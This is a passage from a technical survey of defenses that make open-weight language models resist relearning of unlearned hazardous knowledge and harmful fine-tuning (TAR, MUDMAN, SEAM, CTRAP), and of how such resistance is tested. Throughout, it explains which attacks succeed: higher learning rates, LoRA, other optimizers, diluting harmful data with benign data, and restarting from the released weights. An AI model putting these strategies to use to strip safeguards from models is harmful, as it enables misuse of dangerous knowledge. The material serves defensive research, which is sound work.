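where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the prediction loss, $h_\theta(x)$ are the activations on retain text $x$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are those of the model at the start of the second stage. In the biology runs the outer loss counts four times as much as the retain loss.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation and memory the method needs. A 64-step run contains every shorter run, so the developer can treat points along it as separate attacks of different lengths. Tamirisa and colleagues take the outer gradient at only some of these points, for example every fourth, and add each gradient to a running total so that they needn't keep the whole run in memory. Training an eight-billion-weight model still took eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 750 outer steps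 included 48,000 relearning steps and, at one outer gradient for every four of those, 12,000 outer gradients. Their RMU baseline took 250 steps in all. Shankar and colleagues call TAR's training computationally intensive and cite a report that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness with less computation.

### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that an attacker could not remove the protection even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They tested this with up to 28 attacks per subject, some as long as 5,000 steps. For a later version of the paper, they corrected two errors and reran the tests with up to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the later results in the last column.

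| Subject | No defense | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | TAR after attacks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 28.6 |

No earlier method resisted relearning nearly as well, but the model's utility fell sharply. With the biology defense, accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects dropped from 67.3 to 54.9 percent. When the outer loss had the same weight as the retain loss, accuracy on those subjects was 62.5 percent in the corrected tests, and biology accuracy after the attacks was 39.9 percent.

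In one attack on the biology model, the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. With LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, it took fewer than 20 steps for the loss to reach the range where knowledge usually returns. A loss above 7 means the attacker failed to recover hazardous details and ended up with a model that could hardly write about biology at all. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where TAR kept forget accuracy low, retain accuracy after the attack was also low. They consider this the attacker's problem, but it could also affect an honest user whose data happens to contain some forget material.

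Their ablations show which stage provides the resistance. The table gives the corrected biology results.

| Version | MMLU, unrelated subjects | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Second stage only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Here, the first stage lowered the score at release but changed the result after attacks by only 0.3 points, although Tamirisa and colleagues call it important for strong resistance. Without it, biology accuracy fell from 47.3 to 35.5 percent during the attacks, which again suggests that fine-tuning was breaking the model.

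Ordinary fine-tuning still worked in a mild test. Two epochs of training on economics raised economics accuracy from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and biology accuracy by only 2 points. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks, so the test gives little evidence about users who need to train more aggressively.

### MUDMAN's single loop

TAR restarts its copy at every outer step and throws it away after 64 relearning steps. MUDMAN keeps one copy for longer and updates both models in turn:

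1. Every few loops, replace the copy with a fresh one of the main model.
2. Take a retain step on the main model.
3. Take a relearning step on the copy, using forget data.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient at the copy, filter it with Disruption Masking and normalization, and apply it to the main model.

Every relearning step updates the main model. Because the main model keeps changing after each fresh copy is made, the copy is no longer exactly what relearning from the current weights would produce. Sondej and colleagues found that this still worked better than the nested version. They train only one matrix in each feedforward block, so the loop needs memory for one model plus three extra sets of those weights. Each loop takes five forward or backward passes.

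They also suggest why simulated relearning helps. Ordinary unlearning may switch off the parts of the network that produce the knowledge without erasing them. Dormant parts have little effect on the output, so the gradient doesn't reveal them. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates these parts, and the gradient at the copy then shows where they are. The two-weight model behaves this way. Its forget gradient has a length of 0.0014 at $(0.001, 0.001)$ and is about 340 times longer after 64 relearning steps.

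One discarded variant fits this account. It located the relevant weights only once, using gradients from the original model, and reused those gradients throughout. It performed about as well as the full method early in unlearning but then fell behind, apparently because the stored gradients had gone out of date.

The simulated relearner's contribution depends on the task. Removing it clearly made unlearning less robust in the WMDP biology test on Llama-3.2-1B, but results were mixed in tests that measured the forget loss on Python code and biology text. The relearner didn't help at all when the target was a tendency towards cruelty instead of knowledge. Most of MUDMAN's 40 percent lead over TAR comes from the mask, so the lead is not mainly evidence that MUDMAN simulates relearning better.

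The comparison left out TAR's first stage, but judging by TAR's own ablation, this should matter little for resistance. The compute budget is a bigger concern, because each method had 480 forward and backward passes in the WMDP test and at most 300 in the others, less than 1 percent of what the original TAR used. MUDMAN is better at that budget, but TAR's resistance grows with the length of its simulated attacks, and the comparison doesn't show which method would be better if both had far more compute.

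### Attacks outside the simulation

A defense trained this way fits the attacks in its inner loop, and a real attacker need not use any of them. One of the errors in the first TAR paper illustrates how narrow the fit can be. A fault in the data-loading software overrode the random seeds, so the test attacks presented their data in orders that had also occurred during training. Qi and colleagues, working independently, found that the outcome changed with the order of the data. After fixing the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one attack with five different orders. The loss stayed high for the first 500 steps every time, but varied widely between runs after that. (The other error was that the retain data contained a good deal of forget material, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts.)

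TAR, whose simulated attacks all trained the full model, also failed against attacks that used LoRA. MUDMAN's resistance to LoRA is unknown. Sondej and colleagues tried LoRA for relearning but got unpredictable results, so they settled on plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate.

TAR provides some evidence that training against more varied simulated attacks improves robustness. An early version failed against attacks that mixed retain data with biology data, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the inner loop. Average biology accuracy after two such 500-step attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. Improvement on those two attacks alone would have lowered the overall average by only about 2 points, so the addition must also have helped against the other 24, by about 8 points on average.

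Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a model trained against 64 simulated attack steps resisted attacks several times as long. Raising the number of simulated steps from 8 to 64 made the attacker's loss higher and kept it high for longer. They expect that adding LoRA attacks to the simulation could fix the weakness to LoRA, but they did not try it.

Sondej and colleagues found no benefit from training several copies instead of one with the same total compute. They attribute this to each copy repeating much the same relearning. But they scored every version against a single fixed attack, so they could not have detected whether several copies protect against a wider range of attacks, which is the main reason to use them.

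Adding attacks to the inner loop cannot cover every choice an attacker might make. None of the biology attacks in the corrected tests used a learning rate above $4\times10^{-5}$, the highest in training. Four of the 26 used Adadelta or momentum-based gradient descent at the same learning rates as AdamW, which are probably too low for those optimizers. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker's choice of optimizer affected relearning more than the learning rate did, and that three of the five optimizer settings they tried did not work as attacks. Including weak attacks in an average makes a defense look better. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), none of the well-known unlearning methods tested prevented relearning on WMDP biology once the attacker had tried enough learning rates.

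TAR also minimizes an average, the expected outer loss over the simulated attacks, so a large gain against five of them can outweigh a failure against the sixth. An attacker with the weights can try all six and keep whichever works. Training against the worst attack at each step would match this threat better, but the developer would have to simulate every candidate to find the worst one.

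## Making relearning harm the rest of the model

Attacks on TAR often produced a model that had regained little biology knowledge and could hardly write about the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues treated this damage as a side effect, but a developer can also aim for it by preparing the weights so that any step that relearns the knowledge by lowering the forget loss also raises the loss on ordinary tasks.

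### Opposed gradients

By the earlier expansions, a relearning step $-\eta g_f$ lowers the forget loss by about $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ and changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\,g_r\cdot g_f$. The retain loss therefore rises when $g_r\cdot g_f < 0$, which means that the angle $\varphi$ between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees. Dividing the rise in the retain loss by the fall in the forget loss gives the damage per unit of relearning:

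$$\frac{\Delta L_r}{|\Delta L_f|} \approx -\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2} = -\cos\varphi\,\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

An attacker can compensate for a small forget gradient by raising the learning rate $\eta$, but $\eta$ cancels to first order, so changing it does not make relearning less damaging. The main weakness is that the norm of the retain gradient, $\lVert g_r\rVert$, is small in a well-trained model. Relearning therefore does little damage at first, even when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and any further damage has to come from curvature.

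If $g_f = (3,4)$ and $g_r = (1,-2)$, their inner product is $-5$ and their cosine is $-0.45$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a relearning step lowers the forget loss by 0.25 and raises the retain loss by 0.05, a fifth as much. If that ratio held throughout, lowering the forget loss by 2 would raise the retain loss by 0.4, and lowering it by 10 would raise the retain loss by 2. A high initial forget loss therefore helps the defender.

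But an attacker who adds retain data with equal weight follows $g_f + g_r = (4,2)$, which is perpendicular to $g_r$. The retain loss then stays level while the forget loss falls by 0.20, which is 80 percent of the original decrease. Defenders use the same projection to protect utility. The projection fails only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as with $g_r = (-1.5,-2)$, because every step that lowers one loss then raises the other.

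This approach also needs the forget and retain gradients to oppose each other, but they are usually positively aligned. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports positive alignment in every setting measured, and strong alignment on TOFU.

### How SEAM trains the gradients apart

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed the best-known method of this kind, SEAM. They built it against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker takes a model that refuses dangerous requests and trains it on examples of compliance. Its training objective has several parts:

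1. Compute the harmful gradient $g_a$ on harmful questions with harmful answers, and the benign gradient $g_b$ on ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. In unlearning, these would be $g_f$ and $g_r$.

2. Penalize the cosine between them, which is lowest when they point in opposite directions:

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

3. Raise the loss on the harmful answers by gradient ascent, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. Wang and her co-authors apply the ascent layer by layer and take a logarithm to keep it from wrecking the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the term as $L_{\text{ul}} = -\log \ell_a$, where $\ell_a$ is the harmful loss. Its gradient is $-g_a/\ell_a$, so the push weakens as the loss grows.

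4. Train the model to refuse the same harmful questions, using refusals written by GPT-4o. This is the utility term $L_{\text{up}}$.

5. Minimize the sum $L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

Wang and colleagues trained on refusals instead of using an ordinary retain loss, and found that this preserved utility better. Without the refusal term, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of guessing. Leaving out the retain loss may also help because minimizing it would shrink $g_b$, and noise would then mostly determine its direction.

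The gradient of $L_{\text{sd}}$ involves the Hessians $H_a$ and $H_b$ of the harmful and benign losses. Write $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ for the gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ for their cosine. Then

$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_a\delta_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert} + \frac{H_b\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \delta_a = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b.$$

The vector $\delta_a$ is the part of $\bar g_b$ perpendicular to $\bar g_a$. With $g_a = (3,4)$ and $g_b = (1,-2)$, $\delta_a$ is about $(0.72,-0.54)$. Only perpendicular parts appear because lengthening a gradient doesn't change the angle between it and the other gradient.

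SEAM avoids the Hessians with the same finite difference that Zhao and colleagues used for the norm penalty. It moves the weights a short distance $\epsilon$ along each $\delta$ and computes the gradients again:

$$\widehat{\nabla L_{\text{sd}}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_a(\theta+\epsilon\delta_a)-g_a(\theta)}{\lVert g_a(\theta)\rVert} + \frac{g_b(\theta+\epsilon\delta_b)-g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_b(\theta)\rVert}\right)$$

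Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{L^H_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert} + \frac{L^H_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right) + O(\epsilon^2),$$

where $L^H_a$ and $L^H_b$ limit how fast each Hessian changes near the current weights. The bound shrinks with $\epsilon$, but rounding again limits how small $\epsilon$ can be. A value of $10^{-3}$ worked, whereas $10^{-6}$ and anything from $10^{-2}$ upwards either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the trap. The bound is also loose when a gradient is short, which is likely for $g_b$ in a good model. Computing this term made training about three times as long.

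### What harmful fine-tuning did to SEAM models

Wang and colleagues trained a model with SEAM on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples, then attacked it by training it on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps. They measured harmfulness with a classifier and utility as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores roughly 25 percent. Each table cell gives the SEAM model's harmfulness, then its utility.

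| Attacker's learning rate | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 / 50.8 | 6.0 / 51.0 | 6.7 / 55.2 | 6.9 / 59.3 | 6.2 / 63.3 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2.6 / 47.9 | 6.2 / 50.7 | 6.6 / 52.9 | 6.8 / 56.3 | 7.2 / 60.4 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 3.1 / 42.7 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 5.5 / 39.3 | 6.5 / 45.5 | 0.0 / 31.1 | 7.5 / 46.6 | 2.6 / 28.3 |
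| $10^{-4}$ | 0.2 / 25.8 | 17.5 / 40.4 | 16.0 / 26.6 | 52.5 / 25.7 | 0.1 / 22.4 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 26.0 | 0.0 / 25.3 | 0.0 / 22.9 |

Without a defense, Llama-2-7B reached a harmfulness score of 47.3 at the lowest learning rate and about 80 at the higher ones, while its utility score stayed near 50 throughout. With SEAM, the model remained harmless after a weak attack but became unusable after a strong one. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, its answers were strings of commas and words like "the" and "to".

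Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10 while utility stays above 30. In the main comparison, none of their attacks compromised the default Llama-2-7B, even those that used 10,000 harmful examples or LoRA. But attacks did compromise Llama-3.2-3B at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and Llama-3.1-8B at $5\times10^{-5}$. Llama-2-7B was also compromised when they trained SEAM on half of the harm categories and attacked with the other half. At the lowest learning rate, its harmfulness reached 11.7 and its utility was still 49.7. These failures were narrow, since the undefended models became far more harmful.

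Slower attacks also damaged the model. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, utility fell to 45.5 after 2,500 steps, 39.2 after 12,500 and 25.7 after 50,000. This is consistent with the damage depending on how much the model relearns and hardly at all on the size of each step.

The opposition term causes the collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut its weight $\beta$ to $10^{-4}$, the attack at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ left the model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a utility of 47.3. With $\beta = 0.001$, the model collapsed under the same attack. *Token Buncher* (2025), which combined SEAM's opposition and refusal terms but not its ascent term, also reports that performance falls very quickly under harmful fine-tuning with large batches.

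SEAM did much worse in an outside test. Kuo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SEAM on different data, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent without a defense. SEAM had also lowered its MMLU score from 68 to 63 before the attack. Kuo and colleagues don't report utility after fine-tuning, so the attack may have damaged the model, but a model that produced only commas would be unlikely to give so many answers that a judge counts as harmful.

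### From refusals to knowledge

The gradient condition, the finite difference and the ascent carry over to unlearning if the forget set replaces the harmful answers. The refusal term doesn't, because it teaches the model to withhold knowledge it still has. Wang and colleagues found that an attack without fine-tuning got harmful answers from the SEAM model almost as often as from the original model. To remove the knowledge, a developer would need to replace the refusals with a suppression term such as NPO, and then check that the model keeps its utility without them.

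Opposition should also be harder to achieve for knowledge than for harmful answers. Harmful answers have a different purpose from ordinary instructions, but a virology paper in the WMDP forget set shares its vocabulary, grammar and most of its science with harmless biology. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how forgetting one set of examples can damage closely related examples that share its features. SEAM's experiments test the easier case of separating harmful answers from ordinary instructions, and they include neither WMDP nor TOFU.

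### The collapse trap

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) adopted the same aim in *CTRAP* after testing unlearning as a defense. They applied NPO and RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples. Early in the attack, both defenses kept the loss on harmful data higher and the answers less harmful than in an undefended model, but this advantage was gone after about 400 steps.

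Yi and colleagues blame the model's general adaptability, arguing that a capable model can relearn the harmful task whatever the developer has removed. A simpler explanation, that NPO and RepNoise had only suppressed the behavior, fits the experiment equally well. Better removal won't help if adaptability is the problem, so Yi and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning should destroy the adaptability itself.

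They first define what a collapsed model does. It predicts one fixed token $e$, in their case "error", whatever the text before it:

$$\ell_{\text{C}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This loss is low when the model has collapsed. CTRAP then trains the model to behave well now and to collapse after one simulated harmful step:

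$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{C}}\big(\theta - \alpha\,g_a(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals and helpful answers, $\alpha$ the length factor of the simulated step, and $\lambda$ the weight of the trap. The nested structure is the same as in TAR, but the developer wants the copy to be useless. Expanding the trap term shows how it is related to SEAM:

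$$\ell_{\text{C}}(\theta - \alpha g_a) \approx \ell_{\text{C}}(\theta) - \alpha\,g_a\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{C}}(\theta)$$

Minimizing the second part aligns the harmful gradient with the gradient of the collapse loss, so learning harmful answers also teaches the model to print "error". SEAM makes harmful training steps reduce the model's general performance, while CTRAP makes them push the model towards this specific failure. The first part, $\ell_{\text{C}}(\theta)$, also pushes the released model towards collapse, and the alignment loss has to counteract this.

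On Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score to 65.5 percent without a defense, 61.0 with NPO and 11.3 with CTRAP. Averaged over attacks with 100 to 500 examples, CTRAP lowered the score from 34.2 to 10.4 on Llama-2-7B and from 22.4 to 1.5 on Qwen2-7B. But on Gemma, the score with CTRAP rose from 2.5 with 300 examples to 7.2 with 400 and 11.3 with 500. The score should have stayed low if more harmful training caused a deeper collapse.

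Yi and colleagues give little evidence that the model collapses. They show one answer consisting almost entirely of "error", but their main tables contain no measure of general ability after harmful fine-tuning. They also plot a collapse loss that rises during the attack, although by their own definition it should fall. The trap was also sensitive to $\alpha$, with a harmfulness score of 2.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 8.4 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Training with the trap took 2.8 times as long as ordinary alignment.

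### Away from the released weights

Both methods arrange the gradients at the weights the developer releases, or one step from them. After a relearning step, the inner product $g_r\cdot g_f$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\left(g_f^\top H_r\,g_f + g_r^\top H_f\,g_f\right),$$

where $H_r$ and $H_f$ are the Hessians of the retain and forget losses. If the retain loss curves upwards along the step, the first term strengthens the opposition, much as a hillside gets steeper further up a bowl. With opposed gradients, the second term weakens it if the forget loss also curves upwards, because the forget gradient shrinks as the attacker approaches a minimum. So opposition can last, but nothing in the condition at release guarantees it.

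There is also a limit to how far it can extend. The original model $\theta_o$ had the knowledge and worked well. Let $d = \theta_o - \theta$ be the direction from the released weights back to it, and suppose that both losses are convex, like a bowl. Since $\theta_o$ has a lower forget loss and no higher retain loss, convexity gives

$$g_f\cdot d < 0, \qquad g_r\cdot d \leq 0.$$

If the gradients were exactly opposed, then $g_r = -k g_f$ for some positive $k$, so $g_r\cdot d = -k\,g_f\cdot d > 0$, which is a contradiction. The gradients can therefore be exactly opposed only where the loss is not convex. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so a trap is possible. But it depends on the local shape of the loss, and weights that combine the knowledge with good utility still exist elsewhere.

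Wang and colleagues tried several attacks against the defense. Adding noise to the gradient made little difference, and neither freezing the middle layers nor training the gradients back into alignment raised harmfulness above 10. They attribute this to the difficulty of retracing a path through a very uneven loss landscape. But they don't track the cosine during an attack, and their plots show gradients only for the released weights and omit the direction along which the two sets of gradients differ most.

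Independent evidence shows that CTRAP's link between harmful learning and damage to the model can break. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B on harmful examples for longer and at a higher learning rate than the original tests. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Undefended Zephyr started at 0.664, so the defense had already reduced capability more than the attack did. They used the last checkpoint of CTRAP training without tuning it, which may explain some of that reduction. They object that nothing maintains the link once the weights are public. This objection also applies to SEAM, which they didn't test.

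### Mixing in ordinary data

An attacker who wants a useful model has reason to train on benign data as well as harmful data. If the harmful gradient $g_a$ and the benign gradient $g_b$ are exactly opposed and equally long, no mixture improves both losses. With one fifth harmful data and four fifths benign, the combined gradient is $0.2g_a + 0.8g_b = -0.6g_a$, and a step along its negative raises the harmful loss. Because the benign data outweighs the harmful data, the model doesn't collapse and stays both useful and harmless.

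When Wang and colleagues made 20 percent of the fine-tuning data harmful, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 76.6, while the SEAM model reached 9.5, just under their own threshold. They describe a graceful loss of utility, but the SEAM model's utility only fell from 50.9 before the attack to 50.8 after it, so the model resisted relearning without self-destructing.

In a second test, they kept the harmful data and added a benign loss with a small weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.20 increased harmfulness from 3.1 to 9.4 and utility from 42.7 to 44.6. Both changes favor the attacker, as would be expected if the opposition were only partial. The attacker needed a weight of 1 in the two-vector example, so testing weights only up to 0.20 doesn't settle the main question.

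CTRAP also did well with diluted data. When a quarter of the examples were harmful and the rest were film reviews, Yi and colleagues measured a harmfulness of 3.3 percent on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 28.4 percent without a defense. Here too, they didn't check whether the model collapsed.

### Honest users

When the gradients for harmful and benign training are opposed, benign fine-tuning should move the model further from the harmful knowledge. Benign fine-tuning left the SEAM model's harmfulness score at 4.0, and the model learned new tasks about as well as the undefended model. Wang and colleagues report that it reached 94.4 percent accuracy on film reviews, compared with 94.0 for the undefended model. It scored 17.3 on school mathematics, compared with 18.8, and 51.8 on medical questions, compared with 51.2. Training on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't did no damage either,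 and refusals of safe prompts fell from 16 to 8 percent. CTRAP's average scores over three models were within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three benign tasks.

None of these users worked close to the forbidden material. For unlearned virology, the difficult case is a vaccine laboratory whose papers overlap with the forget set. Fine-tuning on those papers could produce a gradient with a large component along $g_f$, and the trap works the same way for the laboratory as for an attacker with similar papers. Honest users are more likely to trigger the trap when their data is closer to the forget set.

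### Whether a broken model counts as success

Zloczower and colleagues argue that an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense succeeds if it prevents either. On this view, a model that collapses when an attacker retrains it is as well defended as one that resists relearning. Collapse may deter attackers more, because they pay for a training run and get no usable model. A collapsed model is also hard to repair. When Wang and colleagues trained one for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples, its utility rose only from 24.5 to at most 25.8.

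But an attacker with open weights doesn't need to repair the damaged model. They can start again from the original download with a lower learning rate, an earlier stopping point or different data. They can also keep an undamaged copy for ordinary work and use the fine-tuned copy only for the forbidden subject. A large drop in average utility may then not matter, provided the model can still write coherent answers about viruses. In that case, the defence works only if the collapse also destroys the recovered knowledge, and tests on film reviews and school mathematics don't measure that.

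An attacker can also easily notice that the model has collapsed and change the settings. *Fool's Gold* (2026) examines a defense that leaves plausible wrong answers instead, so an attacker who can't check them might not know that the attack had failed. Under attack, an undefended model with 14 billion weights got 51.6 percent of the critical details right, and the defended one got 16.3 percent. Another 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data left the defended model at 16.0 percent, though many wrong details turned into omissions or hedges. These results cover only one model and one kind of repair.

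Making the model collapse during relearning doesn't necessarily slow relearning. Relearning time $T(\theta)$ counts the steps until the forget loss reaches a chosen level, and that loss can fall as fast as before even when the gradients are opposed. By this definition, a model that relearns in 20 steps and breaks in the process has no resistance. It has resistance only if $T$ instead counts the steps until the forget loss is low while the retain loss is still acceptable. With a complete trap, the model would never meet both conditions, so $T$ would be infinite.

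That definition suits deliberate misuse but fits accidental relearning poorly. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on records containing a little forget material wants a working model, not the forgotten knowledge. A method that only slows relearning would leave the model working, whereas one that makes relearning harm the rest of the model could ruin it over data that nobody meant to include.

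## How relearning resistance is tested and what the tests show

A Zephyr model unlearned with RMU stayed near 35 percent on the WMDP biology questions when Li, Wang and colleagues attacked it, but Wang and colleagues restored an RMU model's score to 64 percent with 60 samples. Such conflicts are common because researchers choose their own attacks and ways of scoring them.

### What a sound test needs

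The attacker's data determines what a test can show. Researchers can check whether knowledge is still in the weights by training the model on some facts and scoring it on others that the training data doesn't reveal, as Deeb and Roger did. They can check how hard the knowledge is to teach by scoring the model on the same facts they train it on, but they then need a reference model that never saw the data, because any capable model will learn something from the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues had such a reference in their TOFU test, where the undefended model had never trained on the 20 authors, but not in their WMDP test, where Zephyr already knew the material.

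A test also needs several learning rates for each defended model. For TOFU, Li, Wang and colleagues calibrated one rate on each undefended model and reused it against every defense. This favors any defense that only shrinks the gradient, because the attacker cannot compensate with larger steps.

Learning rates don't carry over from one optimizer to another, or from full fine-tuning to LoRA. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, includes runs with two newer optimizers, Sophia and Muon. Without a defense, Sophia passed a score of 60 percent in about 60 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but Muon had reached only 29 percent after 765 steps at the same rate. On an undefended model with 20 billion weights, LoRA needed 580 steps at $10^{-4}$ and 193 at $10^{-3}$. A sound test includes both full fine-tuning and LoRA, since TAR withstood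 many full fine-tuning attacks but failed against LoRA.

The attack has to run long enough. To check this, Zloczower and colleagues borrow a method from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier). The method is to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack achieves nothing more. They also point out that an attacker chooses the training budget after seeing the released model, so a defender can't rely on training longer than some assumed attack.

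Relearning tests need several random seeds because results can vary greatly between runs. In one test of GradDiff, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that reaching 60 percent accuracy took an average of 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248 over three seeds. Those numbers are consistent with two runs that reached 60 percent in about 80 steps and a third that did not reach it within the limit of 510. A test with only one seed could therefore have made GradDiff look either weak or highly resistant. Qi and colleagues overturned published conclusions about TAR and RepNoise by changing details as small as the seed or the prompt template.

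Finally, the models should have similar utility before the attack, because a badly damaged model is slow to learn anything. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a version of gradient sealing without retain data. Its extraction strength was only 0.8 percent after ten epochs of attack, against 5.4 percent for the full method, but the model was useless, so the low score is not evidence of protection. In their main comparisons, they avoided this by adjusting every defended model to keep at least 95 percent of the original utility at release.

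### Three ways to score an attack

Let $A_k$ be the model's score on the forgotten material after $k$ attack steps, and $U_k$ its utility at the same point. Researchers usually report one of these:

- Steps to a target: the smallest $k$ for which $A_k \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen score.
- Score after a fixed budget: $A_K$ for a chosen number of steps $K$.
- Best score at a utility floor: the highest $A_k$ among checkpoints with $U_k \geq 0.9\,U_{\text{ref}}$, where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the utility of a reference model.

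The number of steps needed to reach a target is the measure closest to the relearning time $T(\theta)$. This number depends heavily on the target chosen, and a run that never reaches the target has no value to report. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues record such a run as 510 steps, their whole budget, so any average that includes one is too low.

A score taken only at the end of a fixed attack budget can miss an earlier peak. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a defended version of Qwen3-8B, its harmfulness score rose to 0.363, where an attacker would have stopped, and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost its general ability.

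The utility floor excludes checkpoints too damaged to use, but it also makes the result depend heavily on when utility crosses the floor, as happened in the gradient-sealing tests.

In the TOFU results of Li, Wang and colleagues for Llama-3.2-3B, how NPO compares with the undefended model depends on the measure. After five epochs, extraction strength was 19.99 percent with NPO and 19.41 percent without a defense, so NPO is slightly worse at a fixed budget. The best score at the utility floor was 4.42 for NPO and 50.75 for the undefended model, so NPO looks more than ten times better by that measure. Both models would have reached a target of 19 percent by the fifth epoch. NPO therefore did not prevent the facts from returning, and its low score at the floor reflects an early loss of utility, as does the low score of gradient sealing on the same model.

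### A sweep of learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten earlier defenses on WMDP biology, most of them applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They attacked each model with AdamW, a common version of Adam, at five learning rates with three seeds each, and recorded how many steps the model took to pass 60 percent accuracy. The table shows the average number of steps for some of the methods at four of the rates. A dash means the model didn't pass 60 percent within 510 steps, in which case the number in brackets is its final accuracy in percent. ELM is an unlearning method that steers the model towards harmless text.

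| Model | Accuracy at start | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | – (55.8) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | – (46.8) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | – (44.4) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| NPO | 28.2 | – (50.6) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5 | – (45.6) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
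| TAR | 29.0 | – (30.7) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8 | not tested | not tested | – (47.6) | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$, most of the defenses seem to work. TAR does best, with accuracy rising by less than 2 points in 510 steps. But at $10^{-5}$, the TAR model passed 60 percent accuracy in about 66 steps, and every other unlearned model in the table did so in 70 or fewer. Testing only at $10^{-6}$ would therefore overstate how well these models resist relearning.

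An attacker can choose the rate, so the lowest step count in each row is the fairest summary. It is 10 for the undefended model, 20 for ELM, 23 for RMU, 40 for NPO, 43 for NPO with SAM, 50 for GradDiff and 66 for TAR. TAR made the shortest attack more than six times as long, but 66 steps is still a very short training run.

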